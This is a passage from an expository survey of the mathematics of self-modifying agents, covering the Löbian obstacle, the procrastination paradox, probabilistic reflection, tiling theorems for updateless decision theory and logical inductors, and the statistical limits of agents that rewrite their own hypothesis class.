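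Any proposed remedy must therefore let an agent approve a successor as capable as itself without letting a chain of such agents pass a task along forever.

### Theories of falling strength

The simplest remedy, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss, gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be ZFC plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. No theory in the series includes the axiom that whatever it proves itself is true, so Gödel's theorem does not rule them out. All of them are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a certain very large infinite set. Logicians usually make that assumption when they want to prove ZFC consistent.

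An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and can't use this argument to justify another. Starting with T₇₀₀ only delays this. One can continue the series past all the finite numbers, but any descending path still ends after finitely many steps.

Leaving the code alone doesn't save any of the seven, because T₇ can't justify trusting an unchanged successor that still uses T₇. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, which seems perverse for a self-improving agent. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent and T₀ doesn't, so the later agent, which uses T₀, couldn't justify a rewrite whose benefit depended on that fact.

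### Endless chains of trust

To avoid running out of theories, one could number them upwards, so that T₀ proves the soundness of T₁, T₁ proves the soundness of T₂, and so on without end. In the naive version, T₀ can show that anything it proves has a counterpart in T₁, by adding one to every index in the proof. T₀ can therefore prove its own soundness, which makes it inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevented this by adding a condition to the soundness axiom. T₀ can verify the condition for each theory separately but not for all of them at once. The resulting theories are consistent but unsound, and in one version they prove that standard set theory is inconsistent.

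The unsoundness is unavoidable in any infinite series of theories in which each proves the soundness of the next. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that such theories can be true only of "nonstandard" numbers, which include the ordinary whole numbers and others larger than all of them. For example, a chain of agents using these theories can prove that someone will press the button at some numbered step, although nobody presses it at any step reachable by counting up from 0.

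Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a way out that she and Paul Christiano found at a workshop in December 2013. Each theory proves less about the next one. Theory Tₙ consists of PA and one further axiom:

if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent

For any particular n, PA can decode the number and check it. If ZFC is consistent, the check always succeeds, so T₅ proves that T₆ is consistent, T₆ proves that T₇ is consistent, and so on without end. PA cannot prove that the check succeeds for every n, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. As a result, no theory in the chain can use this argument to prove its own consistency. All the theories are sound if ZFC is consistent.

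Consistency is less than the agent wanted, but it is enough for some statements. Suppose T₆ proves "for every time t, the robot has not destroyed the warehouse by time t", and a program can check the condition for any given t. If the statement were false, the check would fail at some t. PA could carry out that check, and so could T₆, which would then prove both the statement and its negation. Since T₅ proves that T₆ is consistent, T₅ can conclude that the statement is true. This works for every statement that says a checkable condition holds for every number. Logicians call these Π₁ statements.

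"Someone will press the button eventually" doesn't have this form. No finite check could refute it, because however long the button has gone unpressed, someone might still press it. An agent using T₅ therefore can't conclude that the button will be pressed just because T₆ proves it. The restriction that makes Fallenstein's sequence seem limited thus also protects it from the procrastination paradox. The sequence is better suited to goals of preventing something than to goals of getting something done.

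Fallenstein and Soares extend it to expected utility by using discounting. The claim that an action is at least as good as the fallback compares two infinite sums, which no one can finish adding up. They restate the claim to say that, for every pair of time limits, the action's discounted utility up to the first limit, plus the most it could gain afterwards, is at least the fallback's discounted utility up to the second. If the claim is false, a finite calculation will show that, so the claim is a Π₁ statement. The agent can then justify an unlimited series of rewrites, provided that a program can exactly compute the discount factors and the expected utility at each step. This excludes agents with AIXI's beliefs and agents that do not discount.

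The theories in the sequence still get weaker, since Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ does and a little more. But Fallenstein shows that, by a standard measure of strength, they stop getting weaker after some point, so later agents don't decline as they do in the sequence descending from T₇.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains another device, in which the theory refers to a number k without specifying its value. When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its predecessor may conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps, if k is above zero. Someone outside the system can take k to be as large as they like, so the trust need never run out. But it is hard to say what an agent using this theory would believe about k.

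### Replacing proof with probability

Probability offers another way out, since an agent that is almost sure of its own reasoning might not need a proof of it. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) introduced a system by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. MIRI described it as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that truth in a language cannot be defined within that language. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presented it as a new approach to the problem of agents that adopt successor versions of their own code.

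The system can know its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect. If it gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that the probability lies between a and b. Consider the sentence "this sentence has a probability below one half". If its probability were below one half, the system would be certain of that, and so would give the sentence a probability of 1. If its probability were above one half, the system would be certain that the sentence was false, and so would give it a probability of 0. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, and the system can't tell whether it is below one half. Self-reference that would produce a contradiction in ordinary logic leaves the system with only a very small uncertainty about its own probability.

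This much trust brings back the other failure, the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the system is subject to it in almost the same form as proof-based systems are. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* also proves that such a system must give probability zero to the combined claim that its probabilities are coherent and that it knows them in this way. No evidence can raise a probability from zero, so the system can't gradually come to trust itself by gathering evidence. These results concern a system that reasons about its own probabilities in full generality. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle itself does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he didn't show that such agents would keep their properties.

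### The Gödel machine's double difficulty

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine faces the obstacle twice. When it considers rewriting itself as another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it cannot prove that those axioms are consistent, so it can't establish that the new machine's later decisions will be good. It could choose a successor with weaker axioms, but this has the drawbacks described above.

The second difficulty affects every rewrite, even one into a simple program whose value the machine can calculate exactly. The machine has to prove that the rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is and continuing to search. If the rewrite is worth 0.74 and the best possible policy is worth 0.9, the machine has to prove that staying as it is will be worth less than 0.74. But a machine that stays as it is will carry out any rewrite for which it finds a valid proof. If its axioms are inconsistent,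 every rewrite has a valid proof, and the proof searcher might find one for the best policy first. Staying would then be worth almost 0.9. To rule this out, the machine would have to prove that its axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's theorem it can do that only if they are inconsistent.

A person would dismiss this possibility, because a contradiction in the axioms is very unlikely and a lucky one even less likely. If the machine could assign this possibility a probability of one in a billion, it would hardly affect the comparison. But a proof that the rewrite is better has to cover every case that the axioms leave open. The machine can rule out this case when delay would lose enough utility, as in Schmidhuber's lever example, but most useful rewrites aren't so urgent.

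### What a rule for rewriting could not repair

Both agents are right to rank their options by expected utility, but they get stuck or go wrong when calculating the part that depends on the successor's behaviour. The ZFC-based robot would approve the better program if it could establish what the program is worth, and the agent with the button would press it if it knew that waiting was worth 0.

A separate rule for self-modification would not help with that term. The procrastinating agent never changes its code, so neither a ban on rewriting nor a penalty for it would affect the agent's reasoning. An agent needs as much reason to trust an unchanged successor as a changed one. The standard model's assumption that future selves will choose well hides this problem, and treating those selves as part of the environment makes it explicit.

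It is less certain how far the difficulty extends to agents that don't rely on proofs. The reflective oracle and the probabilistic system are evidence that procrastination can affect them too. The evidence is weaker for the Löbian obstacle, which depends on requiring a proof that covers every case. People rely on mathematics whose consistency they can't prove, and engineers could build an agent that did the same, acting on its successor's proofs without first proving that they are true. The agent's approval of its successors would then depend on the engineers' judgement of the theory behind those proofs.

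## Conditions under which an expected-utility agent has no wish to change itself

Gödel's theorem limits an agent that needs a proof before it trusts its successor, but an agent that ranks actions by expected utility needs only an estimate. Demski and colleagues study expected-utility agents in *Understanding Trust*. They label some actions as self-modifying, but the agent ignores the labels and ranks all its actions together. In their terms, an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it would not prefer to modify that other self, given the chance. A property of the agent tiles if its earlier selves trust its later ones. This section covers the conditions under which no rewrite has strictly higher expected utility than every ordinary action.

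### Why probabilities may avoid Löb's theorem

This work starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities. Suppose a system assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and can prove "if the system gives φ a probability of at least 0.9, then φ". If a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem held, the system would have to accept φ, whatever φ was.

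Armstrong showed that no reasonable system can obey such a theorem. The false statement 0 = 1 gives a counterexample. The system can disprove it, so it gives the negation a probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the system can also prove that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 0.9. It can then prove the statement "if the system gives 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the condition is false. Yet the probability it gives to 0 = 1 stays as low as before.

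A proof-based theory T can't take the same step. T can disprove 0 = 1, but it can't prove that it doesn't also prove 0 = 1, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. With probabilities, a statement and its negation can't both have probability 1, because their probabilities must add up to 1.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem also fails for a probabilistic system. The proof relies on the fact that when T proves a sentence, T can also prove that it proves that sentence. A probabilistic system has only approximate information about its own probabilities, and the proof needs the exact values to return to the original sentence.

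This removes an obstacle to self-trust but doesn't give the agent a reason to trust itself. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warned in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle would not be resolved until someone had a computable version of the theory and had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it. In a discussion under *seeking collaborators*, its author says that he has lost interest in the logical approach to tiling. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that proving that a system's safety properties persist is a better aim than trying to prove every action safe.

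### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Demski and colleagues chose updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, because an agent that follows it should have little reason to bind its later self. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before making its observation, so it pays in counterfactual mugging.

Threats are another example. A causal or evidential agent might like to deter others from breaking a contract by threatening to retaliate. Once someone has broken the contract, however, retaliating would only lower the agent's utility, so it would not retaliate. Such an agent could therefore gain by rewriting itself in advance to retaliate. An updateless agent carries out the threat without a rewrite if it would have wanted to commit to it beforehand.

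There are two main versions of the theory:

UDT 1.0: π\*(o) = the action a with the highest E[u | π\*(o) = a]

UDT 1.1: π\* = the policy π with the highest E[u | π\* = π]

Here π\* is the agent's own policy, u is utility, and E is an average under the agent's prior, its beliefs before any observation. Under UDT 1.0, the agent waits until it observes o, then uses the prior to calculate the expected utility if its response to o were a. The observation determines which entry in its policy the agent fills in, but does not change the probabilities. Under UDT 1.1, the agent fills in every entry at once. Both definitions refer to the policy they define, which is harmless because a program can refer to its own source code.

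### Choosing the whole policy at once

Under the fairness assumption, two policies have the same expected utility if they have the same effective policy. A policy's effective policy behaves the same outwardly but makes no rewrites. Demski and colleagues consider it fair for a decision problem to punish agents for walking east, because an agent can walk some other way. It would be unfair to punish them for running on a certain type of processor or for being written in C++. The mother who offered lunch to a child that made itself find meat repulsive was unfair in this sense, because a child that never ate meat would behave the same way and get no lunch. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since otherwise the environment could reward agents for changing themselves.

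By Theorem 1, if fairness holds, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Any such policy π has an effective policy eff(π), which contains no rewrites and is therefore its own effective policy. Since π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility by fairness. The agent can therefore do just as well without rewriting itself, though it might still rewrite itself in a tie.

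Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying. One calculation determines the response to every observation, so no decision depends on trusting a later one. Repeating the calculation at each step would not help, because each run would produce the whole table of responses again. The calculation is also too large for any powerful agent. With two actions and only 20 possible observations, UDT 1.1 has to compare 2²⁰ policies, more than a million, while UDT 1.0 compares two actions each time an observation arrives. An agent that could make the larger comparison would know all its successor's choices in advance, but under the Vingean principle it must trust its successor without that knowledge.

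### Two buttons

UDT 1.0 makes each choice only when it comes up, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red button or a green one, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

Let p be the agent's prior probability that its other press is green. Pressing green is then worth 10p dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − p), so the agent presses green only if p is above 1/3. If p is 0.2, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4, so it presses red. If p is still 0.2 at the second press, it presses red again and leaves with $5.

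UDT 1.1 avoids this mistake because it compares the four possible policies and finds that pressing green twice is worth the most. Dai proposed it in 2010 to deal with problems like this one. UDT 1.0 would also press green if nobody told the agent which press it was making. The two situations would then be the same observation, so the policy would have one entry for both, and the agent would be choosing between $10 and $5.

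An agent that fails in this way has a reason to rewrite itself. Suppose the agent can, at the first press, press green and also change its policy so that the second press is green. This option is worth $10, compared with $4 for pressing red, so the agent takes it. A proof that UDT 1.0 tiles therefore has to assume that such problems don't arise.

Theorem 2 does this most directly, by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own action after the same observation. The two-button example violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is better overall but pressing green looks worse each time. Given the assumption and fairness, the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy, so each action in the effective policy must look at least as good as the action the agent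 would otherwise take. None of those actions is a rewrite, so no rewrite can look strictly better than every ordinary action.

Demski and colleagues object to their own proof because it assumes most of what they wanted to show. The agent trusts itself only because they assume it considers its own decisions good, and nothing about how it makes those decisions supports that opinion.

### An agent that reasons about its own rule

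Theorem 3 gives the agent a better reason for trusting itself, at the price of more assumptions. There are five of them:

- *Limited self-modification.* Each rewrite changes one entry of the policy, which can't be the entry that called for the rewrite, and the action it installs is not itself a rewrite.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* Making a rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it when the policy already contains the action that it would have installed.
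- *Faith in joint argmax.* "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. Consider the best pair of actions for two different observations. The agent may not know what the second action in that pair is. Even so, its expected utility given that it will take "the second action in the best pair", whatever that is, must be at least as high as the value of the pair.
- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the action that looks best after one observation, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair.
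- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it will do whatever the UDT 1.0 rule selects, though it may not know what that is.

Suppose the delivery robot is at the depot and can install a patch, m, that makes it drive slowly in rain. Or it can take an ordinary action, such as pretending to install the patch or leaving at once. Write E[a] for the robot's expected utility if it does a at the depot, and E[a, b] for its expected utility if it also does b in the rain. In each line after the first, a is whichever ordinary depot action gives the highest value.

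| Value | Relation to the line above | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E[m] | | The value of installing the patch |
| E[pretend, slow] | Equal | Fine-grained fairness |
| Highest E[a, slow] | At least as high | Pretending is one of the ordinary actions |
| Highest E[a, b] for any b | At least as high | Driving slowly is one of the options in rain |
| Highest E[a, the rain action in the best pair] | At least as high | Faith in joint argmax |
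| Highest E[a, whatever looks best in rain] | Equal | Action coordination |
| Highest E[a] | Equal | Knowledge of the decision procedure |

The value never falls from one line to the next, so the best ordinary action is worth at least as much as the patch. This holds for any patch that satisfies the assumptions, so the robot never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

In the last three lines, the robot doesn't know how fast it will drive in the rain. It knows only how it will choose, and it trusts the choice on that basis. The earlier suggester-verifier design was in a similar position after reading its successor's code, but it needed an axiom to trust the successor's proofs. Here the assumption of faith in joint argmax serves the same purpose as that axiom.

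### Knowing what a choice is worth before making it

Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They say it almost violates the Vingean principle, because the robot must value its later actions as accurately as if it could predict them, even though it doesn't have to predict them.

Suppose leaving the depot at once is worth 0.8 if the robot then drives slowly in rain and 0.5 if it drives fast. Pretending to install the patch wastes a little time, so the corresponding values are 0.7 and 0.4. Installing the patch is worth 0.7, by fine-grained fairness. A robot with perfect faith expects its later self to choose the better speed, so it values leaving at 0.8 and doesn't install the patch.

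Now suppose the robot has not yet worked out which speed it will later choose, and considers the two equally likely. It values leaving without the patch at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The patch is worth 0.7, so the robot installs it. If it had left at once, it would have chosen to drive slowly anyway and got 0.8. In this small example the robot could avoid the mistake by comparing two numbers, but a real decision about the road may take more calculation than it can do at the depot.

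The theorem still holds if the robot makes the opposite error and overestimates its later choices. If the robot expects its later choice to be worth 0.9 when it is really worth 0.6, it will refuse a patch worth 0.7 and lose 0.1. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions for not wanting to change even when it ought to change. The procrastinating agent with the button overestimated its later choices in this way.

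The assumption also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The self-referential system of Christiano and colleagues shows how it might do this without contradiction, but no computer could run that system, and Demski and colleagues say a theorem based on it would still be somewhat unrealistic.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a draft on the website of Eduard Kapelko, a doctoral student in mathematics, replaces the assumption of perfect faith with a margin of error. If the assumption fails by at most ε, the argument in the table still holds with ε added at one line, so a rewrite can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. In the robot's case, the best pair is worth 0.8 and the robot's estimate is 0.65, so ε is 0.15. The patch looked better by 0.05, which is within that bound.

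The draft then argues that learning can reduce the average error to zero if the agent faces the same decision repeatedly. The agent has to try every combination of actions infinitely often, but can do so more and more rarely. It can learn what an irreversible rewrite is worth without making it, since under fairness it can pretend to make the rewrite and then take the action the rewrite would have installed. This makes the assumption more plausible for an agent with many similar decisions, but only slightly more so for an agent considering a single radical change to its architecture. The draft also retains the restriction to rewrites that change one entry.

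### Rewrites that change more than one entry

That restriction excludes most rewrites of practical interest. A new driving program, for example, would change the robot's response to thousands of observations. Demski and colleagues expect that one could weaken the restriction considerably, but action coordination compares only two entries at a time, so it would probably have to become stronger.

A version of the button problem with three presses shows why. Suppose the agent gets $10 if all three are green, $5 if all three are red and nothing otherwise, and is almost certain that the other two presses will be red. A rewrite that makes one of the others green is useless, because the third press will still be red. For any two presses, red and red looks best, so the agent seems well coordinated. But the agent would want a rewrite that turned both of the other presses green, because it could then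 press green now and get $10.

Requiring a rewrite to install only an ordinary action rules out chains, in which one rewrite leads to another. Short chains may be manageable. Demski and colleagues think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is. If a rewrite alters infinitely many entries or starts an endless chain, some of its consequences will still lie ahead however long the agent waits. A robot could learn within a week whether driving slowly in rain was a good idea, but it couldn't learn from any finite trial the full effect of a rewrite that committed every later version to rewriting itself again.

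An earlier version of the proof assumed a weaker form of faith but a much stronger condition on coordination. It required that learning what the agent does after one observation never change which action is best after another. This would exclude ordinary plans, such as carrying an umbrella to work only if one would remember to bring it home. Demski and colleagues consider the version with pairs an improvement.

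### An earlier result for logical inductors

The assumptions about faith and self-knowledge concern what Demski and colleagues call computational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of calculations one hasn't done. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for it. The theory requires anyone who knows the definition of π to be certain of every digit, because the definition determines them all. But someone who can't compute a distant digit would sensibly give a one in ten chance that it is a 7.

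The best-developed theory of such uncertainty is logical induction, which *seeking collaborators* credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet on mathematical statements. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability, that a bookmaker could otherwise offer you a set of bets on which you were sure to lose, assumes that you and the bookmaker know the same things. That is hard to define when the bookmaker may have calculated for longer. Logical induction requires only that no efficient betting program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A system that meets this standard, called a logical inductor, learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

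Some years before *Understanding Trust*, Sam Eisenstat proved a tiling result for an agent that decides using a logical inductor. At each step, the agent chooses 0 or 1. A known formula gives the utility of any infinite sequence of choices, and the agent picks whichever number has the higher expected utility according to the inductor. It may also consider letting another program make its next k choices. Eisenstat showed that, for any fixed k, the agent's expected gain from this eventually falls to zero or below.

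The formula gives later choices less and less weight, so the possible gain would shrink to zero even for an agent that chose badly. Eisenstat therefore rescaled utility at each step to keep the difference between the two present choices significant. The proof first shows that the agent comes to trust itself for one step, then uses this to show the same for two steps, and so on up to k.

The result covers only programs that the agent can simulate in advance, because the proof replaces the other program's choices with an explicit list of zeros and ones. It excludes programs whose choices depend on the inductor's own future beliefs, including successors that think the way the agent does. Trusting itself over simple programs is much easier for an agent than satisfying the Vingean principle.

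The fixed number of steps was another limit. Each further step of trust depends on another estimate becoming accurate, and the estimates improve at different rates. If the agent needs more estimates each day, there may never be a day when all of them are accurate enough. One account compares the agent to a person who would reach a distant island by swimming steadily, but stays on the shore for fear of giving up partway.

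Eisenstat also had to assume that the agent's estimate for "taking an action" matches its estimate for the best specific action, even if its recent choices had been different. This is close to faith in joint argmax, and some environments violate it. Suppose the environment predicts which of two actions the agent will choose, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The agent learns that it always gets 0. But each action is the unpredicted one about half the time, so the inductor's estimate for each is about 0.5. The agent then expects less from choosing for itself than from either specific action.

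The utility formula also depended only on the agent's actions, so it could not represent a predictor that responds to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would look back at its past choices, calculate that taking both boxes would always have earned $1,000 more, and take both. The result therefore did not cover the problems that give causal agents a reason to rewrite themselves.

| | Eisenstat's result | Theorem 3 |
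|---|---|---|
| How the agent forms its beliefs | A specified algorithm | Any method that satisfies the assumptions |
| What the agent compares itself with | Programs that it can simulate | Rewrites of one policy entry |
| How it knows the value of its later choices | Partly by learning | By assumption |
| Predictors of its policy | Excluded | Allowed if they are fair |

### Bad starting beliefs

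Updateless decision theory requires an agent to do what it would have committed to at the start. An obvious next step would be to give such an agent the beliefs of a logical inductor, but its choices would then depend on the inductor's earliest beliefs, which are its least reliable. Those beliefs can be almost anything, because the inductor has had no time to compute.

Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to describe how such an agent should behave. The coin is biased, every degree of bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some trial tosses before the one that matters. As before, the predictor asks for 10 on heads and pays 100 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular trial tosses. The agent should then use the tosses to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it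 is below 10/11. At 10/11, the expected gain of 100 × 1/11 equals the expected loss of 10 × 10/11.

If the predictor instead averages over all the trial tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores them and treats the coin as fair, so it pays. In each version, the agent uses the evidence exactly when the predictor does. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, acting on what it has worked out since the start unless it has a good reason not to. They do not yet know what conditions on its early beliefs would make it do this.

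It is also unclear what counts as an observation for such an agent, since its beliefs change when it thinks as well as when it looks. Demski and colleagues suggest treating its entire state of belief as the observation. But a statement listing all the probabilities the inductor has assigned so far would be longer than any statement it has assigned a probability to, so it would assign no probabilities to its own possible observations. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its beliefs to these longer statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with a few more requirements of this sort, UDT 1.0 would tile under computational uncertainty. One such requirement is that the expected value of a sum equal the sum of the expected values. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced a version of UDT for these agents, but they did not consider it very good and proved no tiling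 theorem for it.

### From decision theory to trust between reasoners

A sequel, *Communication & Trust*, followed later in 2025. It removes the separate class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain, and instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to the Mars rover example, where driving over the rocks may or may not damage the rover's computer. According to Demski's working notes (2025), the idea came from Garrabrant, who suggested after a conference talk that the theorems would improve if different instances of an updateless agent could communicate. Demski started from a proof sketch that turned out to be wrong, then developed the idea partly with Claude 4, an AI model made by Anthropic.

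By 2026, Demski had made perfecting decision theory a lower priority, according to his research description for MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. He now studies agents that do update on their observations, which he considers somewhat closer to what happens at the leading AI companies. His model has two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI, and he asks when the first should trust the second.

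There can be a simple reason to trust a reasoner that updates when nobody is making predictions about it. The walker with the umbrella, for example, does better by leaving the decision to a later self who has seen the sky. The earlier self has no reason to bind the later one, because both want the same thing and the later one knows more. An AI system that knows more than its users might deserve similar trust, but the users would need some reason to think that its beliefs are better than theirs and that it will use them for the users' purposes.

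*What comes with cheap math?* (2026) describes a project of this kind by its author and Anson Berns. The project takes an existing theory of when to defer to another person's judgement, applies it to logical inductors, and tests various designs for a trustworthy inductor against that criterion. Berns concentrated on negative results and the post's author on positive ones. They mostly asked the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 for proofs and had it check them in Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematics. Several times, they found that the result described in English differed greatly from the statement Lean had verified. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether the theorem describes trust in any useful sense.

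The project gives up some of what *Understanding Trust* was designed to cover. The project's agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and its model leaves out updatelessness and self-fulfilling prophecies. Such an agent may trust a successor that differs from it only in knowing more, yet still have reason to rewrite itself before meeting a predictor.

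## Whether agents that make errors need separate rules

An agent that misjudges an ordinary action can usually see the result and do better next time. If the delivery robot takes a flooded road, it arrives late, records the delay and avoids that road afterwards. But if it installs a patch that stops it recording delays, it won't learn from any late arrivals that follow. The best reason for giving rewrites their own rule is that the agent's predictions are imperfect, and a bad rewrite can damage its ability to correct them.

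### Errors that stay the same size and errors that grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) uses the model of Everitt and colleagues, but replaces the perfect agent of Theorem 16, whose later versions always act as well as the first would have, with agents that are imperfect in one of four ways. For each kind of imperfection, it works out how far the agent's expected utility from step t onwards can fall below what it could have been, without discounting that loss back to the start.

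With γ = 0.9, the most an agent can expect from any step onwards is again 10. The worst cases are then as follows.

| Imperfection | Worst-case loss at step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The utility function is wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 for ε = 0.01, at every step |
| The probability of any event is wrong by up to ε per step | A fixed bound | Under 2 for ε = 0.01, at every step |
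| The agent discounts the future too steeply | A fixed bound, set by the right and wrong discount factors | |
| The agent's choice at the start falls short of the best by up to ε | ε/γ^(t−1), but no more than 1/(1 − γ) | For ε = 0.1: 0.1 at step 1, 2.4 at step 31, 10 from step 45 |

The first three agents choose perfectly according to slightly wrong standards. An agent whose utility function is off by 0.01 a step can overrate the policy it picks by at most 0.1 in total and underrate the best policy by at most 0.1, so it loses at most 0.2 in utility compared with the best policy. Rewriting itself doesn't increase this maximum loss, because the agent never adopts a successor that looks worse by its own nearly correct standard. The successor therefore has the same error as its predecessor.

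The fourth agent has the right standard but doesn't always choose the best option. Its loss can grow over time because discounting makes late losses look small from the start. Losing everything from step 45 onwards is a loss of 10 at that step, but only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, from step 1. An agent that is allowed to miss the best total by 0.1, or 1%, may therefore choose a chain of successors that work perfectly for 44 steps and do nothing useful afterwards. Steeper discounting allows this collapse to happen sooner. With γ at 0.99 instead of 0.9, and the same 1% shortfall, the loss could not be total until about step 460.

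The bound also limits only the average loss over histories, so a particular history can go wrong much sooner. If some observation has a probability of 0.01, a successor that fails completely after seeing it on the first step loses 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 on average, which is within the 0.1 allowed.

The agent has lost at most 0.1 by its own discounted standard, which is not much, but the result matters to designers who care about step 45 as much as step 1 and gave the agent a discount factor only because planning further ahead was too hard to compute. The paper considers this the likely situation.

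The paper's contrast with an agent that never rewrites itself assumes that this agent's way of making decisions stays within ε of the best after every history. Without that assumption, a fixed policy can also work well for 44 steps and then fail, since a policy may depend on the length of the history. An agent that keeps its accurate procedure stays accurate, but one that may replace it has a guarantee only for the first step. The danger is therefore that a small error can lead the agent to discard the procedure that was keeping later errors small, rather than that rewriting multiplies errors by itself.

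These are worst cases, and the model leaves out any human operator who might step in. It also assumes that the agent knows which policy it is installing. So a robot that misjudges how its successor will drive belongs in the last row of the table, with the errors that can grow, even though it is natural to say the robot lacks knowledge.

### Rewrites that outgrow the evidence

An agent can also harm itself by becoming too flexible. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a learner that sees labelled examples and picks a rule from a set of candidates, its hypothesis class. In standard learning theory, a class is learnable if some finite number of examples makes it very likely that the chosen rule will do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule in the class. This guarantee is "distribution-free" if it holds for any source of examples, provided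 the examples are drawn independently from that source.

Whether such a guarantee exists depends on the capacity of the class, usually measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the robot learns which flooded roads it can cross from the depth of the water. If every candidate rule is "don't cross above this depth", the VC dimension is 1, because one depth can get either label, but no such rule forbids a depth of 10 centimetres and allows 20. If the rules are instead polynomials in the depth, with a positive value meaning "cross", a polynomial of degree k can change sign k times, so the class can label k + 1 depths in every possible way. With degree 30, the robot could perfectly match any record of 31 different depths, even one with labels chosen by coin toss, so a perfect match would be no evidence that the rule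 is right about the next road.

A learner's hypothesis class normally stays fixed during learning, but a self-modifying agent can replace it. Wang and colleagues prove that the distribution-free learning guarantee still holds if and only if the set of all rules the agent could reach by rewriting itself has a finite VC dimension. If the dimension is finite, a large enough sample gives a reliable estimate of every reachable rule's error. If it is infinite, then for any number of examples there is a larger set of cases that the reachable rules can label in every possible way, so labeled examples from that set don't determine the labels of the rest.

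The limit must apply to the classes taken together. The first version of the paper limited each class separately, but a later version, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, limits their union. A class with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0 because it can't label anything in two ways. But if the robot can look at its records and then rewrite itself into any of infinitely many one-rule programs, it is choosing among all those rules, and the small size of each program gives no protection.

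The utility-maximising agent in the paper's theorem does cross this line, but it is a peculiar one. It makes any edit that it can prove will raise its utility immediately, and its utility function includes a bonus for capacity itself. It therefore keeps adding capacity as long as doing so doesn't worsen its fit to its present data. An agent of the kind Fallenstein and Soares describe would count the later loss of learning against the edit, if it foresaw that loss. The theorem shows that a series of edits that each look like an improvement can leave an agent unable to learn, but not that those edits maximise expected utility.

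Wang and colleagues also tested this in a small simulation in the first version. A program classified noisy data with polynomials of rising degree, up to 30, using 150 training examples and five random seeds. One policy accepted every more complex model that fitted the training data no worse, and it ended with an error of 0.409 on new data. A cautious policy that required better results on separate data, and also capped capacity, stopped early with an error of 0.350, about 14% lower. Since 35% of the labels were flipped at random, no method could be expected to do much better than 0.35. The cap may have had no effect. The settings list it as 31, and if capacity is counted as the degree plus one, even the most complex model available did not exceed it, so the test on separate data may explain the whole improvement.

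The theorem also has fewer practical implications than it may seem to. Large neural networks often generalise well even though their capacity is far too high for worst-case guarantees. The later version of the paper acknowledges this and claims only that an agent whose capacity can grow without limit has no such guarantee.

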